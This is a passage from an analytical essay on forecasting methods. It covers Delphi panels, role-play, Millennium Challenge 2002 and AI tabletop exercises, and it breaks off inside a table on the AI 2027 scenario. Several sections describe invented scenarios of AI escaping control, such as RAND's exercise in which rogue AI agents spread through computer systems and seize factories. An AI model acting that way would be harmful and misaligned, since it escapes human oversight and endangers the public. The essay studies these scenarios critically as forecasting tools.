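In 1970, Murray Turoff proposed a different kind of panel, the policy Delphi, for policy questions that have no single correct answer. It is meant to bring out disagreements and the assumptions behind them, rather than produce consensus. Panelists typically rate how desirable an option is and how feasible or likely it is on separate scales.

In 2024, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues asked a Delphi panel of 29 experts about AI governance in Europe (*Governing rapid technological change*, 2025). The experts rated statements from "very unlikely" to "very likely" and again from "very undesirable" to "very desirable". One statement was that the EU will establish citizen panels or similar bodies for AI governance. The experts tended to find the most desirable policies, such as more citizen participation, less probable.

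This gap shows that the experts could tell what they wanted from what they expected. Their expectations may still have been biased, because they might have rated citizen panels as even less likely if they had cared less about them. Their answers also can't be given a Brier score, because "unlikely" isn't a numerical probability. The study was a loose version of Delphi. Only 12 of the 19 people in the second round had taken part in the first, and Ojanen and colleagues gave them general findings to reconsider instead of full results. That suits a study that is mapping opinions, but the answers haven't been through the process that the experiments tested.

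Japan's surveys now separate the two questions as well. For the eleventh, the National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) examined the society people want and the technology experts expect separately, then combined them. In the twelfth, which covers about 836 topics, experts say how important each topic is, when it will arrive and what Japan should do first, according to NISTEP's invitation to take part (2024).

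### Delphi studies of AI

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a review of 13 Delphi studies on AI's future from 2014 to 2024. In the largest recent Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. The experts estimated how likely each risk was to cause harm of different sizes by late 2030, once assuming that governments and companies add no new safeguards and once assuming that they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". They gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe in the first case and 12% in the second.

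The design keeps these conditional forecasts separate from any view about which safeguards are right, but the forecasts will be hard to score. Saeri and colleagues described the two cases only briefly, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. In 2030 people could disagree about which case had come true. "Catastrophe" is also a broad category that includes both a million deaths and a financial loss of $100 billion, which a single bad hurricane can cause.

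The panel estimated that, with no new safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If these risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least $1-0.9^{18}$, or 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the results this way, because the panel never estimated this combined chance and the risks probably overlap. They conclude that risks of this size call for significantly more action, which may well be right but depends on a separate judgement about how much risk is tolerable.

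The study does mix "is" and "should" when it asks who is responsible for each risk. Experts gave each group, such as AI developers or governments, a single rating from 1 to 5. The definition of responsibility covered whether the group ought to lead, whether it has the skills and resources, and how far it causes the harm. Developers of general-purpose AI scored 4 or 5 on nearly every risk. Because the study didn't ask for a separate rating on each of the three parts of the definition, a legislator can't tell whether the experts think developers should pay for the damage or only that they are best able to prevent it.

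Other researchers have replaced the experts with language models. *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025) covers only what will happen to generative AI, and uses text from language models in place of experts' comments. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes a panel of 50 virtual forecasters, all copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, playing 40 roles such as macroeconomist and technology futurist. According to the paper, this variety makes the forecasts more accurate. But copies of one model were trained on the same data and probably make many of the same mistakes, even in different roles. In the formula above, that means a high $\rho$, so the fiftieth copy adds almost nothing to the panel's accuracy.

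## What role-play and war games can show

A Delphi panel asks experts separately what other people will do. In a role-play, participants play those people and react to one another. A tabletop exercise does this through discussion, as in the AI exercises Intelligence Rising and RAND's Day After AGI, while a military war game may add computer models or real troops. The players control only part of the game, but they can surprise everybody, including the organisers, which can make the game look like a small experiment on the future.

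### The parts of an exercise

Suppose a ministry holds a tabletop exercise about a stolen AI model that disrupts banks in two countries. Six parts of the exercise shape how it ends, and any one of them could ensure an agreement before anyone has negotiated.

| Part | What it does | How it could settle the result |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Pays, and sets the question | The ministry asks how the two sides could reach a deal, not whether they would |
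| Designer | Chooses the roles, rules and length | Nobody plays the AI companies that would have to obey the deal |
| Starting situation | Tells players what has happened | Both governments already accept where the attack came from |
| Players | Make the decisions | All of them are diplomats |
| Adjudication | Decides what follows from each move | The facilitator rules that the other side believes an offer |
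| Report | Says what happened and what it means | It records the deal but not the facilitator's ruling |

According to *DeWeerd: A Contextual Approach to Scenario Construction* (2007), a blog post about a 1974 article by RAND's H. A. DeWeerd, scenario designers often start from the crisis they want and work backwards to details that make it believable. That is sensible for practising a response, but the exercise then provides no evidence about how likely the crisis is.

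The choice of players can matter just as much. In the 1950s, RAND's mathematicians and social scientists each ran "Cold War Games" about nuclear crises. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) recounts that the mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons, while the social scientists held back. An observer's idea of how such a crisis would go would have depended heavily on which group's games they saw.

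Roles also change what players believe. In an experiment by Babcock and colleagues, participants read identical papers about a legal dispute and estimated a fair judgment. Those who knew which side they would represent read the evidence in that side's favour, and their estimates differed accordingly. Real negotiators probably do the same, so this bias may make a game more realistic. But it also makes players poor judges of how likely an agreement is after they have spent a day arguing for one side.

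### Students against game theorists

Before a shake-up of New Zealand's electricity market in 1999, executives at Contact Energy role-played the managers of competing generators. The behaviour in the role-play was so unlike what the executives expected that they ignored it. One manager later said the exercise had foretold the future, as the company found out "to our cost".

Kesten Green tested role-play more systematically. Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, used six real conflicts that participants were unlikely to recognise, among them a nurses' pay dispute and a steel company's argument over new plants. Everybody received the same description of a conflict and the same list of three to six possible decisions. They used one of three methods:

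- People using unaided judgement, mostly students, read the material and picked the decision they thought most likely.
- Game theorists, who study strategic choices mathematically, did the same by email. Green wrote to 558 of them, and 21 took part.
- Role-players, also mostly students, each adopted one role before reading about the conflict. They then met the other parties and negotiated, typically for up to an hour. The decision their group reached counted as its forecast.

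The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts.

| Conflict | Guessing | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists seeking government support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| Plan for a distribution channel | 33 | 5 | 31 | 75 |
| American football players' pay | 25 | 27 | 29 | 60 |
| Investment in steel plants | 33 | 29 | 22 | 59 |
| Drug company's policy | 20 | 34 | 84 | 76 |
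| Nurses' pay | 33 | 68 | 50 | 82 |
| **Average** | **27** | **28** | **37** | **64** |

The game theorists did better than unaided judgement only because of the drug company case, the only one in which nobody played the opposing party, the drug's consumers. When Armstrong (2002) excluded that case in *Assessing Game Theory*, the game theorists' forecasts were 28% accurate and role-play's were 61% accurate. Using experts for the unaided forecasts wouldn't have helped much. Green and Armstrong later collected 106 forecasts from experts and 169 from novices on eight conflicts for *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, and neither group did much better than guessing.

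The advantage seems to come from the interaction. *Role thinking* (Green and Armstrong, 2011) tested the common advice to put yourself in the other side's shoes. In the study, 27 naval postgraduates and 103 other students considered how each party would see nine conflicts, then predicted the decisions. Their accuracy was little different from the 28% expected from guessing, according to the paper's 2009 version. Groups that acted out the same conflicts were right 60% of the time. An analyst who tries alone to think like Beijing may therefore gain very little.

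### How far to trust the 64%

Green and Armstrong chose the six conflicts. Four of them, and 119 of the 158 role-play forecasts, came from Armstrong's earlier research, in which role-play had already done well. This could make role-play look more accurate than it is, although it also did well in the two conflicts that Green added, the steel plants and the nurses.

The economist Herbert Gintis told Green that predicting decisions in individual real conflicts is "not what game theory is good at". Green allowed that game theorists might do better on other kinds of conflict. Green (2004), in *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement*, dropped the drug company conflict and added three new ones, for a total of eight. Even with the new conflicts, game theorists did no better than students using unaided judgement. Game theorists were right 31% of the time and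 students 32%, while role-players were right 62% of the time.

The number of conflicts is still small. Green's statistical tests treated every forecast as a separate piece of evidence, but twenty-two groups playing the same nurses' dispute tell us mostly about that dispute. It is safer to count conflicts. Role-play beat the game theorists in five of the original six. If each method were equally likely to win any given conflict, role-play would win at least five with probability

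$$\frac{6+1}{2^6} \approx 0.11$$

so this result alone could easily be luck. Role-play beat unaided judgement in all six, which would happen by luck only once in 64 times.

No independent team seems to have replicated these tests, either. Green, Armstrong and their colleagues ran them, and Armstrong has recommended the method to business readers through Knowledge at Wharton. In a better test, outsiders would choose conflicts that are still unresolved, so the descriptions couldn't hint at the outcome. Green wrote the steel case from a documentary about the decision, but participants in all three methods could see any hints in it, so hints probably don't explain the whole gap.

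Role-play therefore deserves some weight for forecasting what a few parties will do in a dispute with a short list of possible outcomes. But a crisis over AI might involve a dozen parties, and forecasters would not be given a list of outcomes that was sure to include the right one.

### Knowledge or ideas

Green could compare each role-play with an actual decision. RAND had no such decisions to check its nuclear crisis games against, and its staff disagreed about the games' value. *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007) describes how Robert Levine, Thomas Schelling and William Jones argued about this in 1964 in drafts circulated by internal mail.

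Levine doubted, with good reason, that crisis games were a sound source of knowledge about real crises. A game follows only one of many possible paths, which the players and umpires make up as they go. If a blockade works in the game, that may only mean an umpire thought blockades work.

Schelling, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, defended the games. He had argued in 1961 that people use them because no straightforward analysis will "predict an outcome" or map all the routes a crisis could take. He later added that however good your analysis, you can't list the things that would never occur to you, but an opponent can think of some of them. In the bank exercise, the Chinese team might demand the American developer's security logs before discussing anything else. If no American official had considered that possibility, it is worth knowing about, whether the real chance is 2% or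 60%.

The two positions are easier to reconcile than the exchange suggests. A game can produce an idea worth having before anyone knows whether it is right, but it is a mistake to treat the game as a test of that idea. Levine still thought the dispute was relevant in 1991, when RAND published the exchange as *Crisis games 27 years later* (Levine, Schelling and Jones, 1991).

Edward Parson's 1996 essay "What Can You Learn from a Game?" considers four uses of simulation games: running experiments, instructing decision makers, encouraging creativity and insight, and bringing together what different specialists know. According to the blog post *Parson: What Can you Learn from a Game?* (2007), Parson found games unsuitable for most experiments because they are hard to repeat under controlled conditions. This applies less to simple games such as the nurses' dispute, which Green's groups could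 replay many times because it needed only five students and an hour.

Some designers have tried to make complex games repeatable too. *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World* (Niblack and Kanter, 1990) describes a crisis game designed at RAND so that researchers could record the play, change a key variable and run it again. In an invented example, players are assigned at random to twenty runs of the bank exercise, ten with an incident channel between the governments and ten without. They reach an agreement in eight of the runs with the channel and three of the runs without it. If the channel made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about one time in fourteen. The result would be moderate evidence that the channel changes how these players behave in this game, but it wouldn't show whether the channel would change how two presidents behave.

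### Millennium Challenge 2002

In *Your Boss, Players, and Sponsor* (2014), Stephen Downes-Martin of the US Naval War College examines the pressure on people who run war games. He calls the director's superiors, the senior players and the sponsor the "three witches", after *Macbeth*. The director needs all three for the game to succeed, but they frequently try to influence its design, even during play.

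The most famous dispute of this kind concerns Millennium Challenge 2002, which US Joint Forces Command ran that summer. The exercise cost $250 million, involved 13,500 personnel and combined simulated forces with live ones. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* describes it as an assessment of "Rapid Decisive Operations", the command's own concept for future wars.

In the Millennium Challenge war game, Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, led the Red team, which played a hostile power in the Gulf in a scenario set in 2007. General Buck Kernan, who headed the command running the game, had promised "free play" in which Red could win. *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) recounts that Van Riper received an ultimatum from the American Blue team and struck first, with missiles and speedboats full of explosives. The simulated attack sank nineteen ships, including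 an aircraft carrier, in perhaps ten minutes, and Kernan had the umpires return the ships to the game.

Van Riper listed his complaints in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002). By his account, the umpires recorded only four ships as destroyed because they started from the minimum Blue needed to continue. From 29 July, the exercise director bypassed him and gave orders to his chief of staff. The umpires forbade Red to use chemical weapons and prepared to switch off air defences that were in Blue's way. When Blue lacked the forces to capture four islands, the umpires had Red write a surrender for two of them. Blue also couldn't find Red's commander, so the umpires scripted his location every day until his planned death on 9 August. Van Riper concluded that most encounters were "built backward" from an outcome the umpires wanted.

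At a press briefing transcribed in *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), Kernan replied that Van Riper had judged an experiment as if it were an ordinary exercise. In a war, Blue would have waited for chemical weapons to disperse, but it couldn't do so in the experiment because real paratroops were waiting and their transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours.

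Kernan also questioned what the sinking showed. The simulation copied the positions of the live ships, which had to use designated training lanes, so the simulated fleet sat close to shore instead of over the horizon. Staff had switched off some of the simulated ships' defences because they kept attacking civilian traffic. Kernan denied that anyone had decided the results in advance, though he regretted using the words "free play".

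Van Riper wasn't neutral either. According to Zenko, he already distrusted the new concepts and set out to expose their weaknesses. Zenko also mentions a naval expert who corrected for one fault in the missile model and found that the fleet lost only one fewer ship, but that correction didn't address the fleet's position.

Kernan had good reason to refloat the ships, since the troops would otherwise have wasted their time, but that doesn't make Blue's later victory evidence that its concept works. The command conceded in its own final report, which Zenko quotes, that the umpires constrained Red until "the end state was scripted", and that this ensured a Blue victory. Yet officials had told the press that the exercise validated every major concept. Kernan was more careful at the September briefing, saying that only two of the four main concepts were ready to go forward.

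The scripting did less damage to some other findings. Kernan wanted to know whether a commander aboard an aircraft could plan an assault while in contact with hundreds of colleagues, and a test of the communications doesn't depend on who wins. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, made a similar distinction in its *Phase I Report of the DSB Task Force on Joint Experimentation* (2003). It praised the quick assembly of a joint headquarters but wasn't convinced that the exercise had shown much about the broader theories of war. It also complained that the command's presentations mixed results with "interpretations, judgments, and opinions".

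Outsiders had little chance to tell these apart for themselves. A researcher requested Van Riper's report in 2013, and according to the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed U.S. Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024), the Pentagon took eleven years to release part of it.

### Seven games out of ten

One run of a game, even an atypical one, can show that a plan has a gap or that a response is conceivable. Blue's plan, for example, had no good answer to an enemy that attacked first, even though its own analysts had noticed Red practising for a simultaneous strike. The planners would still have to check that the gap was in the plan and not in the simulation, which is why the position of the ships matters. A response is conceivable if somebody in the role has thought of it.

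Suppose ten teams play the bank exercise and seven reach an agreement. Ten runs are too small a sample to establish a 70% chance of agreement. Even if the runs were independent draws from all the ways the crisis could go, the usual 95% confidence interval would be about 35% to 93%.

The ten teams aren't independent samples either, because they share a briefing, a set of rules and probably a facilitator. Adding more teams wouldn't correct a mistake they have in common, as with Delphi panellists who share a hope.

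And every run starts with the crisis already under way, so the figure could only be a conditional forecast. Suppose that the 70% is somehow right, that such a crisis has a 4% chance of happening before 2029, and that without one the chance of an agreement is 6.5%. The overall chance is then

$$0.04 \times 0.70 + 0.96 \times 0.065 \approx 0.09$$

A forecaster could accept the result of the games completely and still agree with the Metaculus forecasters' 9%.

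Green's results suggest that the most common ending deserves attention. In five of the six conflicts, most role-play groups reached the same decision as the real parties. If seven out of ten teams reach an agreement, a forecaster who had put the chance of agreement after such a crisis at 20% has some reason to raise that estimate. Nobody can say by how much until games of this kind have a record of predicting real crises.

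## Tabletop exercises about AI

Most of the crises in AI exercises haven't happened, so nobody can yet compare the players' decisions with real ones. Researchers can still examine who plays, what the rules reward and who decides the result of each move. The best-documented exercise is Intelligence Rising, a game about a race to build very advanced AI.

### How Intelligence Rising works

Researchers in Oxford and Cambridge began trying out role-plays about AI in 2017. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes more than 30 early events. In the free-form version, players took whatever actions they liked and a facilitator decided what happened. One game ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1%, a mostly contented public living on a universal basic income, and China preparing to build a small city on Mars.

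Players were told to be realistic but not too cautious. As a rule of thumb, one in ten of their actions should be one they thought had only a 10% chance of being taken. This rule is sensible because a history of only the most likely choices would contain fewer surprises than real history does. It also makes the exact course of any game very unlikely. A game with forty actions would include about four of these unlikely actions, and if they are independent, the chance of all four being taken is $0.1^4$, or one in 10,000.

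The later version has fixed rules and usually four teams: the American and Chinese governments, an American company such as Alphabet or Microsoft, and a Chinese one such as Tencent or Baidu. Each turn covers two years.

1. The teams negotiate.
2. Each team chooses two policy actions, which can be anything the players think of, and divides its research effort among AI projects. It can keep its choices secret.
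3. The facilitator resolves all the actions together, using judgement, dice and each team's scores for budget and for soft, hard and cyber power.
4. The facilitator describes the new state of the world.

Research follows a "technology tree", a chart of which advances unlock which others. One branch covers language and models of the world, and the other covers AI that learns by trial and error. New products also create "concerns", such as misinformation, which reduce global stability if nobody deals with them. "Radically transformative AI", at the top of the tree, would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that deploys it rolls dice to find out whether it is safe.

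*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes a game meant both to explore plausible AI futures and to raise awareness of catastrophic and existential risks. These purposes can conflict. Someone exploring futures should be just as interested in a game where the danger turns out to be small, while someone raising awareness has already decided that the danger deserves more attention. A game that leaves players more worried has served the second purpose, whether or not the worry is justified.

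### Forty-three games, mostly from memory

The 2025 study covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. The clients included university courses, student groups, think tanks, two insurance companies and four AI companies. Another five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to be very concerned about AI risk. In at least 25 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance, or were training to do so. None of the games took place in China, and the players were mostly from Europe and the United States, so the study is weak evidence about how the Chinese government would behave.

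The data come from three facilitators, who had helped design the game and wrote the paper with Alexander Saeri. They had filled in a form after only 17 of the 43 games. For the study, each reread their own forms and listed the patterns they had noticed. Saeri then led a session in which they grouped these patterns using virtual sticky notes. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge the method's weaknesses, including that designers who also facilitate may end up "pushing narratives in particular directions".

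The paper uses phrases like "often" and "in quite a few games" but gives hardly any counts. Readers can't tell, for example, whether the team in second place attacked the leader in eight games or twenty.

Many of the patterns also follow partly from the rules:

| Recurring pattern | What in the game helps to produce it |
|---|---|
| Governments react late and stability falls | The designers made companies race ahead and create concerns unless governments act first |
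| China nationalises its AI companies more easily than the United States does | The American team has to pass extra checks, such as opposition in Congress |
| Somebody breaks the treaty | The facilitator asks each party in secret whether it will comply or defect |
| States build up military and cyber power | Both count towards winning |
| Each government sides with its own country's company | Nothing in the instructions, since facilitators present all four teams as separate |

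The designers had reasons for these rules, since American companies probably would challenge nationalisation in court and governments often regulate new technology late. But a game that assumes these outcomes can't be evidence for them. The last row is more informative because the players came up with the alliances themselves, although any group given two American teams and two Chinese ones might do the same.

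The dice also make races look dangerous. Several teams often reach radically transformative AI on the final turn. Each then rolls separately, and the story ends badly if any of the systems is unsafe. If each system has a chance $s$ of being safe, the chance that all $k$ of them are safe is

$$s^k$$

If each team has a 70% chance of building a safe system (an invented figure), the rule makes the world's chance of avoiding disaster 70% with one team, 49% with two and 34% with three. This would be right if the systems failed independently and one unsafe system were enough to cause disaster. But companies that share safety research may succeed or fail together, and a safe system might help to contain an unsafe one. The players can't find out which of these is true, because the answer is built into the rule.

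### Nobody delayed, but some paused

According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, no team delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost all the games. This is their most striking result, because many of the players knew about AI safety and had spent the game talking about it, so their own views should have pushed them towards delay. It also depends less on memory than most of their other results, since a facilitator would probably remember a team that had chosen to delay.

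Even so, "never" in 43 games doesn't mean "never". If the choice came up in 40 independent games, the 95% upper limit on the chance of a delay would be

$$1-0.05^{1/40} \approx 7\%$$

That figure also applies only to players like these in this game. Teams often reached the final technology on the last turn, when a player who waits gives up the chance to win and doesn't find out what would have happened. A real executive who deploys an unsafe system has to face the result and might not survive it. The designers could test whether the game's ending affects players' choices by giving some groups two more turns than they expect and seeing whether anyone waits.

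Players sometimes paused AI development before reaching the most advanced systems, and the facilitators remark that this often led to better outcomes. This is consistent with the finding that nobody delayed deployment, because a pause in development happens before anyone has the technology, while delaying deployment means holding back a finished system with rivals close behind.

The two statements also need different evidence. Observing the players is enough to establish that nobody delayed, but the claim that pausing helped is a judgement about what would have followed from their choice, which the facilitator and the dice decide in the game. If the facilitator thinks extra time makes AI safer, a pause will improve the odds. It might in reality too, but the game isn't evidence of that. The facilitators call such cautious approaches "perhaps less realistic" and report that only a few games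 produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, and that players often defected from these agreements.

The same problem affects the paper's policy advice. The facilitators found that nationalisation, especially when backed by international agreements, solved the coordination problem best, and they recommend that governments assess it early and perhaps prepare the legal means to do it. Preparing the option may be wise, since it takes little effort. But the claim that nationalisation would make AI safer is a conditional forecast, and its main support is the result of a game in which the facilitators themselves decided whether nationalisation worked.

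### A pace chosen for its effect

The designers deliberately made AI advance faster in the game than they expected it to in reality. In 2020 Avin and colleagues listed the "sped-up timeline" among the game's limitations. They explained that it made the game more dramatic, that role-play is best at exploring large changes, and that decision-makers should prepare in case such changes came within decades. They also said they stressed this bias in the debrief after every game. The 2025 paper is more direct about the purpose. The designers set the pace faster than their median estimates so that players would conclude that progress might be faster than they had thought.

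AI progress then sped up, and the facilitators write that, "to our chagrin", the faster pace turned out to be more accurate.

In Murphy's terms, the game's timeline lacked consistency, because it didn't match what its designers believed, but it seems to have had better quality than their sincere forecast. Players who took the debrief seriously and mentally slowed the timeline down would have made it less accurate. This case counts against the view that separating likelihood from effect always improves accuracy, but the result was partly luck. Designers who exaggerate the pace to move their audience will be right when progress is faster than they expect and badly wrong when it is slower. Since the debrief disclosed the exaggeration, players could at least decide for themselves how much to allow for it. The judgement that the faster pace was more accurate is the designers' own, and they don't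 compare the game's dates with the real ones.

Running the game changed the facilitators' minds as well. They report that their concern about AI races, and especially about a race causing a war, has "grown significantly" as a result. They had repeatedly seen the trailing side attack when the leader was about to deploy. Over the years they also became more accepting of China winning such a race, provided that an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states.

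They may be right to worry, because a government that expects permanent defeat has a reason to strike first. Games are a good way to notice this, but seeing it once should be enough to take it seriously. Seeing it in the twentieth game adds much less, because all the games share the same victory conditions and similar players. Repetition may also have made AI races seem more likely to the facilitators, who spent almost 200 hours watching people act them out. Carroll's students gave a candidate better odds after imagining that candidate's victory just once.

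They also believe that the game can greatly change players' beliefs, which they describe as an impression from talking to players during and just after games. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the same study, cites a forthcoming evaluation of participants by Lara Mani and colleagues as a source of better evidence. According to the journal version, this work uses surveys and interviews. It would clearly improve on facilitators' impressions, though Mani also helped design the game. It would be most useful to learn whether players' forecasts became more accurate, but that is harder to measure than whether they changed.

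### RAND's Day After AGI exercises

RAND's exercises on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, are shorter and more tightly controlled. For two hours, 10 to 16 people play members of the US National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The players need no preparation. The crisis takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's. The players discuss it over two turns, with briefings from an expert, while notetakers record what they say.

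*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second, set a week later, the government learns that the attackers are AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents are spreading through the world's computer systems and taking over factories, for unknown reasons.

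RAND wrote both turns of the exercise beforehand, and no team plays China or the AI, so the facilitator has much less to rule on than in Intelligence Rising. But the exercise lacks the interaction between parties that seems to have made Green's role-players better forecasters. Americans discussing what China might do are more like the people in Green and Armstrong's study who were asked to imagine the other side's view and did little better than guessing. RAND wants to learn which judgements the players try to make and which capabilities and plans they wish they had, and doesn't present the exercises as forecasts.

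The players' preferred response depended on who they thought was to blame. If China had attacked, they would treat it as an act of war and prepare for trouble around Taiwan. If the culprit was a rogue AI, they would need China's help to lock down networks quickly. Doing both would be very hard. Players therefore wanted the government to be able to identify attackers and analyse AI systems fast. They also wanted tougher infrastructure with backups, and a plan written before the crisis.

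Players unsurprisingly wanted to know who was behind the attack, since the scenario had withheld that information. The more useful finding is that the best responses to different culprits were incompatible, so a wrong guess would be harmful. This is also a reason to prepare measures that help whoever the culprit is, such as isolating data centres that the attack may have compromised.

Smith and colleagues often report how many runs produced an idea, which makes their findings easier to weigh than those from Intelligence Rising, though a rarer idea can still be more important. Players in all four runs said that cooperation with China would be vital against a rogue AI, but players in only one run pointed out that the AI might have compromised the telephone and data networks they would need to arrange it.

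The groups differed a great deal:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former US officials | 2 | 3 | 1 | 11 |
| Analysts from RAND and elsewhere | 12 | 10 | 11 | 0 |

Only 17 of the 50 players had worked in government, and 11 of those were in the same run. In the third run, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. When all four groups agree on an idea, that is some evidence that it doesn't depend on having worked in government, but most of the views the report attributes to participants are those of analysts.

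Smith and colleagues call their report an initial view and leave judgements about the best policies until they have enough runs to identify trends. They plan to repeat the scenario with changes, such as giving players the means to trace the attack quickly. That would be much more informative than asking players what they want, since people in a crisis will ask for almost any capability somebody mentions. If players who can trace the attack still can't agree on a response, the government might do better to spend its money on something else.

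The exercises rest on a forecast by RAND's team that the US government is unlikely to deal with AGI mainly through policies made in advance, and more likely to make policy in response to crises. The forecast is plausible, but it is also a reason to hold crisis exercises, and a team that expected Congress to legislate early would probably have designed a different exercise. The team doesn't say how likely a robot insurgency is. It chose to emphasise loss of control because people often describe the potential harm as very large.

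According to the report, RAND paid for the work with its own income and gifts. The named donors are Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Longview, Founders Pledge, Jaan Tallinn, Ergo Impact, DALHAP Investments and Charlottes och Fredriks Stiftelse. Several of them also fund efforts to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings, and nothing in the report suggests otherwise. But donors can still affect which topics researchers study, and those worried about rogue AI are more likely to support a team that studies it. The number of exercises about it is therefore not a sign of how likely rogue AI is.

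RAND has also used the format for other crises. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) cover a scenario called Two Moonshots, and Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report on ten exercises, with 119 participants, about a pandemic that starts with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. Another scenario is called Cyber Surprise. In a blog post on the series, Girven promises a later comparison across scenarios. If the same need came up in both a pandemic and a cyberattack, it would be harder to dismiss as a product of one script.

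The purpose of tabletop exercises has also broadened. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, where 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. The organisers, who included the UK AI Security Institute, designed the sessions to help officials engage with AI risks. Because the sessions are partly lessons, if officials leave more concerned about AI, that shouldn't count as independent evidence that the risks are large.

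### Who plays the careful government

The AI Futures Project runs a tabletop exercise and drew on it in writing *AI 2027*. Players take the parts of governments and AI companies, as in Intelligence Rising, but someone also plays the AIs. That player can react to people's plans, as an advanced AI might, in ways that a script or a dice roll can't. But how dangerous the AIs are in the game can then depend on one player's idea of what an advanced AI would want.

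One player has described two sessions that ended in opposite ways, depending on which government was cautious and competent. Two sessions can't establish that this was the cause, because other players and choices will have differed as well. But if the account is right, how people played Washington and Beijing determined much of the outcome, and their play may reflect their politics more than their knowledge.

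Something similar happened in Intelligence Rising, where players tended to portray China as steady and at least as careful about AI safety as the United States, while a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually disrupted cooperation. The facilitators add that even American players were bad at switching between presidents of different parties. Players with different views of the two countries might have produced the opposite pattern and found it just as natural.

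An organiser could find out how much this matters by assigning the traits at random. In half the sessions, the organiser would tell the American team to be cautious and the Chinese team to be reckless, and in the other half the reverse. The results would be conditional on each government's assigned character, and forecasters could argue separately about what the real governments are like.

### Rehearsing the backlash

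AI companies also hold exercises, and they have more at stake in the result. In October, the Axios article *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported that top executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies were privately working through the political aftermath of an AI catastrophe. They thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. The planners assumed that Democrats, strengthened by the midterm elections, would then move fast to shut down AI.

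OpenAI told Axios that its teams discuss a range of scenarios in "preparedness exercises" and don't treat them as inevitable. The statement doesn't confirm that the exercises cover a public revolt, and Anthropic declined to comment, so the account of the planning's purpose rests on Axios's reporting.

According to Curi, the planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. Executives know that regulation can't pass now, but they want to shape the laws that politicians will turn to after the first disaster. Proposals already range from a mandatory "kill switch" for advanced AI, which has some support in the industry, to a pause in development or a ban on superintelligence. Legislators in a hurry tend to use whatever text is ready, which gives a considerable advantage to a company that has drafted some.

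This clearly serves the companies. It may also serve the public, since Congress knows little about AI and a rushed law could do harm, such as by shutting down systems that hospitals or security teams rely on. But the companies would be teaching legislators how to regulate AI companies, just after one of their products may have caused a disaster. Shell was in a similar position when it took its oil crisis scenario, and the policies it preferred, to the British government.

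Whether a rehearsal helps anyone besides the company depends on which options it includes. Practicing how to restore services, trace the attack and switch off the company's own model would help the victims, while practicing which senators to call would mostly help the company. Outsiders can't tell how much time the companies spend on each, because the exercises are private. Congress could run the same scenario with its own staff, who would write the questions and invite the companies to answer them.

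The planning also involves a forecast. Many industry insiders told Axios that they expect a major event within six to 12 months, which means by October 2027. If they believe that, banks and water companies need the warning at least as much as lobbyists do. The forecast would be more useful if it gave a probability and defined "major event".

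## AI 2027: a forecast written as a story

Most of the exercises described so far leave open how likely their stories are. In April 2025, five authors published *AI 2027* as a forecast, with dates and numbers that readers can check (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). *AI 2027* describes how AI could surpass people at every mental task by the end of 2027. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, left OpenAI in 2024 over concerns that the company was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). He now leads the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario.

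The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* says in its introduction that the authors' "goal is predictive accuracy" and that the scenario is "not a recommendation or exhortation". The authors also hope to start a conversation about "how to steer toward positive futures". These aims are compatible, since people who want to prevent something have good reason to forecast it accurately. But such people also have a reason to make it frightening, so their forecasts need to be checked against events.

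### One vote, two endings

The main character is OpenBrain, an invented American company that uses AI to speed up its own AI research. China steals one of its models in February 2027. OpenBrain then passes four milestones in ten months:

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best programmer's work in AI research, faster and cheaply | March 2027 |
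| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for every mental task in AI research | August 2027 |
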